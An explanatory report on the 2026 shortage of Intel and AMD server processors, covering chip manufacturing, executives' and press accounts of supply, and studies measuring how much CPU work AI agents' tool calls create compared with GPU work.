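# AI agents and the 2026 shortage of Intel and AMD processors

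## CPUs, GPUs and how a server processor is made

In early 2026 Intel and AMD, the two American companies that supply most of the world's server processors, ran short of central processing units (CPUs). Both said that demand had exceeded their forecasts, and both named AI agents as a main reason. By March, Nikkei Asia reported, the lead time (the wait between ordering a chip and receiving it) had grown from one or two weeks to months, and makers of PCs and servers were paying more. Demand has since fallen for PCs but not for servers. Manufacturers shipped 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026), a firm that tracks the chip market. That was almost a quarter more than the 6.59 million shipped a year earlier, but still too few to fill the orders.

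### What each chip does

A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. It has a fairly small number of powerful cores, each working through its own list of instructions. A laptop chip might have eight or a dozen cores, while the largest version of Venice, AMD's newest server CPU, has 256. These cores suit work in which each step depends on the one before it. For example, a bank's software checks a password, then looks up the account, then decides whether the balance covers a payment.

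A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, because a computer can calculate each pixel's color independently. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying a list of 8,192 numbers by a square matrix of that width takes about 67 million multiplications, which are also independent of one another. A CPU can do this arithmetic, but far more slowly, so AI companies use GPUs, or accelerators designed for the same arithmetic, for training and for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output.

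A GPU cannot run a server alone, however. A CPU has to start the machine, fetch data from disks and the network, convert a user's text into numbers, send the GPU its next calculation and collect the answer. In an AI server, the industry calls this CPU the head node, or host CPU. At a June investor conference, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, said that there was traditionally one head node for every eight GPUs and that the proportion of CPUs was rising (AMD, 2026). A slow CPU leaves GPUs idle, and Matt Ramsay, who runs AMD's investor relations, said customers judge a head node mainly by how well it keeps the much more expensive accelerators busy.

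Most server CPUs work in machines with no GPU, running databases, websites, payroll systems and other ordinary software. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm, forecasts that 48.6 million server CPUs will ship in 2027, of which 35.3 million will go into general-purpose servers and 9.8 million into AI servers (*Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施 2027年伺服器CPU出貨量將突破4,800萬顆 Arm架構伺服器CPU佔比估提升至32.5%*, 2026). AI can still be the reason for buying a general-purpose server. In January 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce expected Google and Microsoft to buy more of them because of the growth in inference (*Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026*, 2026).

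An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, other software performs it, and the model receives the result. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix an error in how an online shop calculates sales tax. The model, running on GPUs, requests the file that contains the tax calculation. Each request of this kind, whether to read a file, save one or run a program, is known as a tool call. A CPU opens the file and sends back the text. The model writes a correction, a CPU saves it, and the model requests a run of the shop's tests. The CPU then runs perhaps several hundred small programs, which can take seconds or many minutes. Two tests fail, their error messages go back to the model, and the model edits the file again. If the programmer had only asked the same model a question in a chat window, the CPU would have done hardly any of this work.

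Until recently, server CPUs were a slow-growing business. Hu recalled that sales of general-purpose server CPUs used to grow by single-digit percentages a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis writes in *Nvidia Vera* that during the same period cloud companies put their money into GPUs and data-center buildings, and that revenue from server CPUs stayed roughly flat.

### The suppliers and their shares

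Intel sells its server CPUs under the name Xeon and makes most of its chips in its own factories. AMD, which sells its server CPUs under the name EPYC, owns no chip factories. It designs its processors and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to make them. To meet extra demand, Intel therefore has to find room in its own plants, while AMD has to get a larger allotment from a manufacturer that also serves its competitors.

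Xeon and EPYC chips share an instruction set called x86, which defines the basic commands they can execute. Its main rival is Arm, owned by the British company of the same name. A program in x86 machine code will not run directly on an Arm chip; a developer has to rebuild it, or translation software has to convert it. Businesses have decades of x86 programs, which is why Ramsay sees what he called "an affinity towards x86" in traditional corporate servers.

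Arm earns most of its money from licensing. According to DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI 浪潮來襲｜重塑伺服器CPU市場競局* (2026), some customers license the instruction set and design their own processors around it, others license ready-made cores or larger blocks of a chip, and Arm now also sells a finished server CPU. The best-known licensees are Nvidia, whose Grace CPU sits beside its GPUs, and the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers. Amazon makes the Graviton chip, Google makes Axion and Microsoft makes Cobalt. TSMC manufactures most of these processors too, so a customer who switches from AMD to Arm will often wait for the same factories.

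Market shares depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Among x86 server CPUs, Intel still sells almost two units for every one of AMD's. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Mercury Research, which tracks processor shipments, put AMD's share of these CPUs at 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Jon Peddie Research put AMD at 34.1% and Intel at 65.9% for the same quarter.

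AMD and Intel are much closer in revenue than in units sold. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* reports, again using Mercury's numbers, that AMD took 46.2% of x86 server CPU revenue in the first quarter of 2026 with a little over 33% of the units. Those shares imply that the average AMD server chip sold for about 1.7 times as much as the average Intel one.

Adding Arm changes the picture again. TrendForce's October forecast for the whole of 2026, which ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026) reports, covers all server CPUs by units:

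| Supplier | Forecast share of 2026 server CPU shipments (units) |
|---|---|
| Intel | about 50% |
| AMD | 27% |
| Nvidia | about 12% |
| Amazon | 4% |
| Google | 3% |
| All others | 4% |

A year earlier, x86 chips had held nearly 90% of this market and Arm chips just over 10%, according to TrendForce figures in 蘇 (2026), *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖*. Mercury's estimate of Arm's share is lower, at 13.2% of server chips in the first quarter of 2026, according to Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom*. Growth during the year may explain some of the gap between 13% and TrendForce's figure of more than 20%, but the two firms also count differently, so Arm's share is best treated as uncertain by several percentage points.

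Larger figures for Arm also circulate, but they measure different things and don't contradict the table. *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (Shilov, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IDC of revenue from complete servers. That estimate counts the full price of a rack of Nvidia GPUs toward Arm's total if the rack's CPUs are Arm chips, although nearly all of the price is for the GPUs. *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports Arm's own claim to more than half the market, which covers only hyperscale cloud computing. Most buyers outside the largest cloud companies still bought Xeon or EPYC server CPUs in 2026.

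### From wafer to server

A server CPU begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. Machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat the cycle to build up billions of transistors and the wiring between them layer by layer. This first stage involves many hundreds of steps and takes months, by far the longest of any stage. Engineers call each generation of this technology a process node; examples are Intel 3 and TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Each chip is designed for a particular node, so AMD cannot send the plans for a TSMC chip to an Intel factory, or even to an older TSMC line, without redesigning much of it.

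Next, probes touch each chip on the wafer to find the defective ones, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. A modern EPYC contains several smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, which a packaging plant mounts together on a substrate. The substrate is the layered board inside the package that connects the silicon to the server's motherboard. Substrates come from specialist suppliers, and a finished wafer is of little use without them. The business risks listed with AMD's February results include the availability of "essential equipment, materials, substrates or manufacturing processes" (AMD, 2026). After packaging, machines test the processor at different speeds and temperatures and sort it by performance into a more or less expensive model. Packaging and testing together take weeks.

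The chip then goes to a server maker such as Dell, or to one of the Taiwanese manufacturers that build machines for the hyperscalers. The server maker fits it to a motherboard, adds memory, storage, network cards and power supplies, tests the machine and ships it. This last stage is quick when every part is on hand, but a single missing part stops it.

According to Hu, the chipmaker's part of this process takes six to nine months. AMD had told investors to expect server CPU revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to be more than 70% higher than a year earlier, and Hu said on June 2 that the wafers behind that growth had started "six or nine months ago". Those wafers had therefore entered TSMC's factories between September and December 2025, before most customers noticed a shortage. On the same schedule, a chipmaker that saw orders jump in January 2026 and immediately started more wafers would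 have had more processors to sell between July and October.

Even that assumes the factory has spare capacity. If the lines are full, the manufacturer has to take capacity away from another product or install more equipment, and a new factory takes years to build. Rearranging existing lines also reduces output. *Processors*, from heise online, describes a production switch at Intel that takes several months and leaves a temporary gap in supply.

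A server processor takes half a year or more to make. Lead times could be as short as one or two weeks only because chipmakers and distributors normally keep finished processors in stock. Once that stock runs out, customers have to wait for chips that are still in production, and the lead time moves toward the length of the production process. A fairly modest excess of orders, if it lasts long enough to use up the stock, can therefore turn a wait of weeks into one of months without any fall in output.

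Memory chips were already scarce when this happened. Jon Peddie Research found that gamers had bought early, in the last quarter of 2025, because they expected memory and solid-state drives to become more expensive. PC Gamer's *AMD's desktop CPU market share climbs almost 10 percent from last year* reports that the research firm also expected CPU shipments to fall in the first quarter of 2026 because of the memory shortage. PC and server makers thus ran short of processors while they were still struggling to find memory.

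## What Intel, AMD and their customers reported from January to March 2026

### Intel's January warning

Intel first told investors in October 2025 that its supply of processors would be tightest at the start of 2026. In *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), the prepared remarks for Intel's January 22 earnings call, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said he was "disappointed that we are not able to fully meet the demand". Chief financial officer David Zinsner explained that Intel had filled strong orders in the second half of 2025 partly from spare stock, which had run out by January. Intel had begun shifting wafers toward server chips in the third quarter of 2025, but those wafers would not leave its factories until late in the first quarter of 2026. That delay of about half a year is close to the production time that AMD's finance chief later described. Until then, Intel was sending customers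 whatever came out of its factories, which Zinsner described as living "hand to mouth" (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Q4 earnings reveal rocky path to recovery*, 2026).

The accounts that Intel (2026) published the same day only partly support him. The value of finished goods in Intel's inventory fell by 19% during 2025, from $3.4 billion to $2.8 billion. Some of that fall was probably unrelated to demand, because Intel sold most of its subsidiary Altera in September and stopped counting Altera's stock. The remaining $2.8 billion is still a lot of chips, though they may have already been on their way to customers or been models that few customers wanted. The balance sheet sorts inventory by stage of production, not by product, so an outsider can't tell how many server processors Intel had left.

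Revenue at Intel's data-center division rose 15% from the third quarter to the fourth, to $4.7 billion, its fastest quarterly growth of the decade. Zinsner said it "would have been meaningfully higher" with more supply, but he didn't estimate the lost sales. Revenue from PC chips fell 4% in the same quarter. Intel was giving server chips priority for wafers from its own factories and buying more wafers from outside manufacturers for its PC chips. For the first quarter of 2026, Zinsner forecast total revenue of $11.7 billion to $12.7 billion, down from $13.7 billion in the fourth quarter, and he expected PC chips to account for more of the decline than server chips.

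Zinsner attributed the strong server demand to companies replacing old servers with ones that use less power, and to a change in how people use AI. Requests typed by humans were giving way to "persistent and recursive commands driven by computer to computer interactions", which is a fair description of what agents do. He did not say how much of the demand came from each, and Intel has an interest in the second explanation because it would mean longer-lasting growth than a round of replacements.

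Zinsner expected supply to improve in the second quarter and in each quarter after that. He reminded investors that the equipment Intel bought in 2026 would serve demand in 2027 and beyond. Any improvement during 2026 therefore had to come mostly from getting more chips out of its existing plants. He also warned that memory chips and substrates were becoming harder to get across the industry, and that rising component prices could hold back sales, particularly of PCs.

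### Reuters on waiting times in China

Neither executive gave a waiting time in prepared remarks. Reuters published the first figures on February 6, in a story about China that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ also carried (RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs* (2026)). Reuters relied on three anonymous sources, who did not all confirm the same details.

Two people said that Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons in China, with a substantial backlog of orders and delivery times of up to six months. Only one person said that prices for Intel's server products had generally risen by more than 10%, though the increase varied by contract. The evidence about AMD was thinner. Two people said that AMD had warned customers of limited supply, but only one of them gave a waiting time, which was eight to ten weeks for some products.

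That person, the only one of the three whose job Reuters described, was a distributor who sells both server CPUs and memory. Distributors handle orders from many buyers, so they are well placed to notice a shortage, but they also profit when customers think they should buy quickly. This distributor, though, said that when memory prices started to rise in China in late 2025, customers brought forward their CPU purchases to lock in cheaper memory. That would make the shortage partly a result of earlier buying rather than greater need. For example, a company that had planned to buy 500 servers in June might have ordered the parts in December instead, which would have lengthened the queue that winter without increasing the number of servers it needed over the year.

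The six-month wait was the maximum reported for particular models in China, which provides more than a fifth of Intel's revenue. The scarce Xeons were the fourth and fifth generations, code-named Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids. Both went on sale in 2023, and Tan had called them "mainstream products" in January. Customers who wanted Intel's newest models might have faced different waits.

Intel told Reuters that the rapid adoption of AI had produced strong demand for "traditional compute". It repeated that inventory would be lowest in the first quarter and that supply would improve from the second. AMD told Reuters it was "confident in our ability to meet customer demand globally" and pointed to its agreements with suppliers, including TSMC. Neither company's statement included a waiting time or a price. AMD's statement doesn't strictly contradict the distributor's, since customers who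 wait ten weeks still get their chips.

### The Morgan Stanley conference in March

The companies said more at Morgan Stanley's investor conference in San Francisco, where AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, spoke on March 3 and Zinsner spoke on March 4.

Su said that she had been optimistic about demand for CPUs, but that it had still "far exceeded my expectations". Her top customers had told her that the industry had "under-forecasted" the demand for CPUs to work alongside AI, according to Zuhair in *AMD Witnesses “Unexpected” CPU Demand From Customers as Agentic AI Accelerates Adoption*. "We are in the process of catching up," she added. Su was recounting private conversations and did not identify the customers, but her account is plausible. A wafer takes six to nine months to become a finished chip, so a forecast that was too low in the middle of 2025 could still have left AMD short in March.

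She attributed the demand to inference, saying "we're seeing a significant CPU demand, frankly, as a result" of it, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *‘CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand* (2026). Inference includes ordinary chatbot answers as well as agents, so her claim was broader than the headlines about agents suggested. Elsewhere in the session, she said that the infrastructure agents require increases the need for computing as a whole.

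Su also acknowledged that supply was tight. She said AMD could meet a large percentage of demand and was working with its suppliers to expand capacity through 2026 and 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices CEO Lisa Su Teases MI450 Ramp* (2026), a software-generated summary of the session. If the summary is accurate, AMD was slightly less confident than a month earlier, in February, when it had expected to meet demand. She was more cautious about PCs, and thought volatile memory prices might make parts of the market weaker in the second half of the year.

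The next day, Zinsner made his best-known remark, that "the CPU has become cool again this year". He said agents need CPUs to coordinate the heavy calculations that other chips carry out. He also said some customers had begun to look at long-term supply agreements, in which a buyer commits to purchases in return for assured supply. Tan had hinted at this in January, when he spoke of working with key customers on their needs beyond 2026. Interest in such agreements is better evidence of demand than enthusiastic remarks on a stage, because a buyer who signs one gives up the freedom to wait for lower prices or switch to a competitor. But the customers Zinsner described in early March were still exploring agreements, which did not commit them to buy anything.

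Zinsner was also more specific about the factories. *INTC Shares Rally On CFO Reassurance Over Strong Server Demand* (Suresh, 2026) reports that many of them were running at more than 100% of capacity. This usually means that a plant is producing more than its rated capacity, so Intel had little room to increase output. Zinsner expected the shortfall to ease steadily but last through the end of the year. That is consistent with his January forecast that supply would improve from the second quarter, because supply can improve and still fall short if demand is growing too.

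Zinsner said that unit sales in the server market had grown by more than 20% in 2025 and would rise "meaningfully" again in 2026. Intel's data-center revenue grew only 5% in 2025. The gap suggests that much of the growth went to Intel's competitors, although the comparison is inexact because revenue also depends on prices, which may have changed.

He again called the first quarter the tightest period and blamed shortages of wafers, memory and substrates, according to Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026). Quartr lists Intel's actual revenue for the quarter as $13.6 billion, almost a billion dollars above the top of the January forecast.

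Intel and AMD executives have reason to describe demand as strong at investor conferences, because doing so lifts their companies' share prices. Intel's shares rose more than 6% on the day Zinsner spoke. Admitting that they cannot fill orders encourages customers to try a competitor, so their admissions of short supply are easier to believe than their explanations for it.

### Nikkei Asia on PC and server makers

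On March 25 Nikkei Asia reported that PC and server makers faced higher prices and longer waits for processors, and other outlets repeated its figures within hours. Prices had risen by an average of 10% to 15%, and by more for some models. PC Gamer's *CPU shortage is getting more serious day by day* reports that the usual wait had grown from one or two weeks to between eight and 12 weeks, with some orders taking longer. Tom's Hardware's *PC makers face shortages of Intel and AMD CPUs* (2026) cites one of Nikkei's sources as saying that waits could reach six months. According to TechSpot (2026), the account of waits growing from two weeks to several months came from a single server manufacturer. The eight-to-12-week figure therefore summarizes what some people in the industry had experienced, and is not an average calculated from delivery records.

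An anonymous executive at a gaming PC brand told Nikkei that Intel and AMD had put server processors first, and worried that "even if we pay more, we still cannot get more". The executive considered the shortage now as serious as the one in memory chips. Club386's *Intel and AMD gaming CPU prices are reportedly going up* (2026) quotes Jose Liao, who manages the systems business at the Taiwanese computer maker Asus, as telling Nikkei that "the supply gap is indeed widening and expecting to continue". He expected the shortage to affect x86 chips most. According to the version of the Nikkei report in DIGITIMES (2026), HP and Dell had noticed since late February that the gap between the processors they needed and the ones they received was growing.

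The Nikkei interviews are good evidence that the shortage had spread to PCs, but weak evidence about whether agents had caused it. PC makers such as Asus know how many processors they ordered and received, and they can hear from Intel that servers come first, but they cannot see what cloud companies do with those servers. PC makers also stood to gain from reports of a shortage, since customers accept higher laptop prices more readily after reading about one.

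Nikkei reported that Intel and AMD had told clients they would raise prices across their entire CPU ranges, Intel from March and AMD from April, according to Wallstreetcn's *CPU Shortage Looms! Intel and AMD Prices to Rise 10%-15% Starting March* (2026). Intel partly confirmed this. A spokesperson told Nikkei that the company had informed customers of "planned pricing updates on select products", according to heise online's *Processor shortage to become acute in the coming months*. That is a narrower claim than the entire range, and Intel did not confirm the size of the increase. The spokesperson attributed the increase first to sustained demand and then to higher costs for components and materials, so part of it would have been likely even without a shortage.

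Shop prices provided an independent check on these reports, but they were hard to interpret. The German technology site heise online found that the price of AMD's Ryzen 5 5600, an old and cheap desktop processor, had risen by about 40% from its low of under €80. This chip uses an older type of memory, DDR4. TechSpot reports that the newer type, DDR5, had become so expensive that many people were keeping processors and motherboards that work with DDR4. The memory shortage alone may therefore have raised the 5600's price, without any effect from AI agents or server orders.

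Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, provided better evidence of the long waits. DIGITIMES reports that its executives said some data-center products were taking up to six months to deliver. They blamed a surge in orders for GPU servers, which had used up the matching CPUs. By the end of March, people in China's server trade, one of Nikkei's sources and Lenovo, which spoke openly, had all reported waits of up to six months. Their agreement makes it unlikely that any one of them invented the figure, but none of them can show how common such waits were.

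Waiting times also cannot show how many more processors were needed. A buyer who expects a long wait may order more than it needs, or place the same order with two distributors and cancel the slower one. Both practices lengthen the queue, and outsiders cannot distinguish these extra orders from real demand. Intel and AMD were better placed to tell the difference, but that winter they publicly described the shortfall in general terms such as "meaningfully" and "tightness".

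Buyers and suppliers disagreed most about the second quarter. Intel had predicted since January that supply would improve then, but Nikkei's sources expected it to be worse than in the first quarter, and the gaming PC executive was preparing for far fewer chips. Both forecasts could be right because Intel was moving its capacity toward servers and more expensive PC processors, so a cloud company could receive more Xeons while a maker of cheap laptops received fewer chips.

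## What CPUs do while an AI agent works

Agents can explain a shortage of processors only if they give CPUs a lot of work. Computer scientists have studied that work mainly by timing agents and comparing the time spent running the model with the time spent running tools. Tools took about 2% of the time in some tests and almost 90% in others, depending mostly on the agent's task and the speed of its model.

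### One turn, step by step

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent turn as one round in which the agent issues one or more tool calls and receives the results. In most of the paper's tests, agents averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task. Suppose the coding agent described earlier, which was fixing a shop's sales-tax calculation, has just edited the file again and is about to rerun the tests.

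The turn begins when the agent's software sends the AI server's head node the whole history of the task: the programmer's request, the files the model has read, its earlier edits and the error messages. The head node's CPU splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a number. It converts the entire history again on every turn, although usually only a few hundred tokens are new. Histories can become very long. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a session recorded from a commercial service in which the model took in 166,721 tokens at its 261st step and produced 151. The GPU cannot start on a request until the CPU has prepared the text, but it normally processes other users' requests while it waits.

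The GPU then reads the input. It has kept intermediate results from earlier turns in memory, in a KV cache, so it processes only the new tokens. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, this cache covered between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input. Next the GPU generates the reply one token at a time, which took more than 90% of the model's time in those tests. The head node does a short job for every token. It collects the token, checks whether the reply is complete and starts the next calculation. The CPU that will run the shop's tests has nothing to do for this agent yet. It is often a separate chip, in a general-purpose server or in the programmer's own computer.

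The finished reply contains a tool call, in this case the command that starts the tests. The command runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops a faulty command from damaging the rest of the machine. A CPU creates the sandbox when the task begins and keeps it until the end, because the sandbox holds the files the agent has changed. The CPU passes the command into the sandbox, runs the tests and sends back the output. *SpecBox* (2026) divides this part of the turn into preparing the sandbox, moving data in and out, and running the tool. In most agent software, all of this starts only after the model has finished its reply.

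While the tests run on the CPU, the GPU has nothing to do for this agent. It can serve someone else, but it has to keep the agent's cache in memory or rebuild it later. The length of the wait varies widely. When Yuan and colleagues ran Google's Gemma model on software-engineering tasks, a quarter of its shell commands finished within 0.09 seconds and three-quarters within 4.3 seconds, but a few ran for much longer and raised the average to 15.8 seconds. Once the tests end, the agent's software adds their output to the history, and the head node starts converting the text again.

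### How much of the time goes to tools

The highest figures come from *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Intel, timed five programs on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel Xeon and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU. The other had Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and an H200, a faster data-center GPU. The AI models used had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

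One of the five programs answered questions by searching 115 gigabytes of web text for relevant passages. It used an exact search, which compares the question with every passage instead of using an index to speed up the search. The search took 81% to 83% of the total time on the first machine and up to 89% on the second. In a program called Toolformer, which sent math problems to the online calculator WolframAlpha, the model took most of the time, about 88% on the first machine and 77% on the second. In a chemistry program, the split depended on the size of the molecules. Calculating the shapes of large molecules took 85% to 88% of the time, but with medium-sized molecules the model took more than half.

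Yuan and colleagues found that tools took a much smaller share of the time. They traced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five sets of test tasks that covered data analysis, software engineering, command-line work and general research questions. They ran it with two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, instead of Anthropic's own, on a server with two Nvidia H100 GPUs and an Intel Xeon. The model took between 71% and 98% of the time, and tools took at most 28.7%.

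Most of the gap comes from the kind of work in each test. The retrieval program made one enormous search and then asked the model for one answer. Claude Code called its model dozens of times per task, and between calls it mostly read files, edited them or ran short commands. Its models also generated a lot of text, which takes GPU time. With reasoning mode switched on, 29% to 68% of their tokens were reasoning. The retrieval program isn't an agent in the usual sense, because ordinary code decides what it does next. When both teams tested coding agents, their results were closer. Tools took 25% to 38% of the time on the first machine used by Raj and colleagues, and at most 17.7% in the software-engineering tests with Claude Code.

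Even the 28.7% overstates how long a local CPU was working. It comes from Gemma's research questions, where the agent fetched 1,810 web pages. Each fetch took about 30 seconds on average, or roughly 15 hours in all, and the local machine probably spent most of that time waiting for a remote server. The agent also made 51 calls to subagents, which are copies of the agent that work on part of a problem, and these took about four and a half hours in total. Yuan and colleagues counted all of that as tool time, although subagents call the model too. The 1,609 shell commands, which are the clearest case of local CPU work, took 55 minutes.

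Souvik Kundu, an Intel researcher, co-wrote both papers, and AMD helped fund the second. Both companies would benefit from evidence that agents need a lot of CPU time, so it is reasonable to ask whether the five programs in the first paper were typical. The exact search in particular looks like an unusually heavy choice. The second paper is easier to trust on this point because its results don't help either company.

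Two later studies show that the share of time spent on tools can vary widely even when the tasks stay the same. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems with the Aries Experimentation Framework*, Park, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source agents on an H100 and found that tools took 13% to 48% of the time. The 48% came from an agent called Hermes on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench 2 was also one of the five tests of Claude Code, in which tools took at most 17.6% of the time. The model probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues used a version of Qwen that activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it writes faster than the models in the Claude Code tests. When the model takes less time, tools account for a larger share of the total.

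Chang and colleagues, a team mostly from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested ten applications. In five of them, the parts outside the language model took the largest share of the time or close to it. The team also ran Claude Code with the same DeepSeek model on different types of request. For questions about movies, business data and databases, the model accounted for up to 90% of the time. For requests that involved maps, Wikipedia or moving data between systems, tools accounted for up to 84%. A company therefore can't tell whether its customers will mostly need GPUs or CPUs just from knowing that they use Claude Code.

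Tool time also doesn't always involve a CPU. In one of the ten applications, an agent that does machine-learning research, experiments took 90% of the time. Those experiments ran in sandboxes with their own GPUs, so a buyer who used the 90% to estimate demand for CPUs would badly overestimate it.

### How hard the tools work the CPU

Timing a tool call doesn't show whether the CPU was at full load or waiting for a web page, so Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured CPU use separately in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*. They ran three types of agent on a cloud machine with 24 virtual CPUs from an AMD EPYC, while the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, ran elsewhere. They recorded the model's replies once and replayed them so that every later test involved the same tool calls. The first two columns of figures below are averages for agents working one at a time. The last column shows how much sooner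 tasks finished when the sandboxes had eight cores instead of two, with a new task arriving every two seconds in both cases.

| Type of agent | Time in local tools | Average CPU use, in cores | Speed-up from 2 to 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 62% | 0.86 | 13 times |
| Coding | 39% | 0.22 | 1.9 times |
| Web search | 10.5% | 0.14 | 1.04 times |

The web-search agents took up to seven times as long as the retrieval agents but used the least CPU time, because they spent about half of each task waiting for other companies' web services. Extra cores made almost no difference to them. The coding agents matter more to the shortage, since coding is one of the main commercial uses of agents. They spent 39% of their time running tools but averaged less than a quarter of one core over the whole task. That works out to a little more than half a core while a typical command was running.

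Some of these commands were waiting for the disk rather than the processor. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, the disk was already writing data at close to its maximum speed when only one task arrived every two seconds. Choi and colleagues concluded that the disk was the main cause of the delays as more tasks arrived. Buying a bigger CPU would not have addressed that cause.

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines which CPU features most affect how long an agent's tasks take. The researchers replayed 39 terminal tasks on a fast Intel desktop processor, changing one CPU feature at a time and subtracting the model's simulated time. Excluding that time, tasks took an average of 25.4 seconds with one core and 24.1 seconds with eight, a reduction of only 5%. A single agent's commands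 seem to run mostly one after another, so the additional cores were little used.

Clock speed, which sets how quickly each core works, had a larger effect. Raising it from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the typical task about 15% faster with one agent and 34% faster with eight running at once. If some of the work speeds up in proportion to the clock and the rest not at all, the 15% gain means that only about a quarter of a single agent's time depended on clock speed. Memory speed made almost no difference.

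These results come from a desktop chip and one set of tasks, but they help explain what large server processors offer agents. A 64-core fifth-generation Xeon, from one of the generations that were scarce in China, has a top speed of 3.9 gigahertz, well below that of the desktop chip. Its advantage is that it can run dozens of agents at once, though it would probably not finish any single agent's work sooner. When Adiletta and colleagues ran eight agents at once, with one core each, the typical task took about 20% longer than for one agent alone, apparently because the cores share parts of the chip such as its cache.

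### When GPUs wait for a slow head node

Most of the studies above count the head node's work, such as converting text into tokens and starting each GPU calculation, as part of the model's time, if they count it at all. Adiletta and colleagues, however, counted the conversion as CPU time. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the head node has too few cores for this work. They used servers with four or eight GPUs and varied the number of CPU cores available to the software that runs the model, from one more than the number of GPUs to eight per GPU. They then sent the server a steady stream of long requests and measured how long a separate test request waited for the first token of its answer.

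With plenty of cores, the first token arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times sooner than with the fewest. Some servers with few cores did not answer within 200 seconds, and the researchers counted those requests as failures. The GPUs were the same in every case, and their ordinary calculations took the same time to within 1%, but the steps in which they exchange results took about three and a half times as long with few cores.

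A large model runs on several GPUs at once, and they have to combine their partial results many times for each token. Each GPU depends on a CPU process to start its next calculation. If text conversion is occupying the cores, one of those processes may have to wait, so its GPU starts late and all the others wait for it. A one-millisecond delay on a single core can therefore hold up eight GPUs for a millisecond each. Standard monitoring software doesn't show the problem, because it counts a GPU that is waiting for the others as busy.

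Agents make this worse because the CPU has to convert the full history into tokens on every turn, while the GPU, thanks to the cache, processes only the few hundred new ones. Chung and colleagues found that with long histories and many requests at once, the conversion took up to about 80% as long as the rest of the wait for the first token.

The experiment deliberately provided too little CPU capacity, and a shorter wait for the first token doesn't necessarily make an agent much faster, because the model spends most of its time on the tokens that follow. Large cloud machines usually have enough cores. Amazon's server with eight H100s, for example, comes with up to 24 virtual CPUs per GPU. Jobs are more likely to have too few cores where several users share a machine or choose their own allocation. In the logs of a university's teaching cluster, Chung and colleagues found jobs that had requested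 a single core for four or eight H100s.

Their price comparison may matter more for the shortage. Adding 16 virtual CPUs to Amazon's eight-GPU server would raise its hourly price of $55.04 by about $0.80, or 1.5%. An AI company that can keep its GPUs busy for that much more has little reason to economize on head nodes, even after a 10% or 15% rise in CPU prices.

### How faster GPUs move the bottleneck

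A faster GPU shortens the model's part of each turn and leaves the tools as they were. Let C be the time that an agent spends in tools and G the time it spends in the model. If a new GPU is k times as fast and nothing else changes, the share of time in tools becomes

C / (C + G/k)

Suppose a coding task takes 100 seconds, with C = 38 seconds in tools and G = 62 seconds in the model. A GPU three times as fast cuts the model's time to about 20.7 seconds. The whole task then takes 58.7 seconds, and tools account for 65% of it instead of 38%, although the CPU does the same work as before. The task finishes only 1.7 times as fast, and no GPU could bring it below 38 seconds.

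The change matters more to a company that runs many agents. Each second of GPU work came with about 0.6 seconds of tool work before the upgrade and comes with about 1.8 seconds after it. To keep the new GPU as busy as the old one, the company has to run three times as many tasks through it, which triples the tool work for its CPUs.

The measurements by Raj and colleagues closely match this example. On the machine with the workstation GPU, their coding program, SWE-Agent, spent 38% of its time running tools on one set of programming problems and 25% on another. On the machine with the H200, the share rose to as much as 65%. A threefold GPU speedup is also plausible, since the H200 ran the model about 2.8 times as fast as the workstation GPU when 128 coding tasks ran together.

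However, the two machines also had different CPUs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the GPU. If the Grace processor took 1.5 times as long as the Intel Xeon to run the tools, a GPU only twice as fast would produce the same 65%, because C would rise to 57 seconds and G would fall to 31. Grace did slow down more under load. When the number of simultaneous tasks doubled from 64 to 128, the average shell command took 1.94 times as long as before on Grace and 1.53 times as long on the Xeon.

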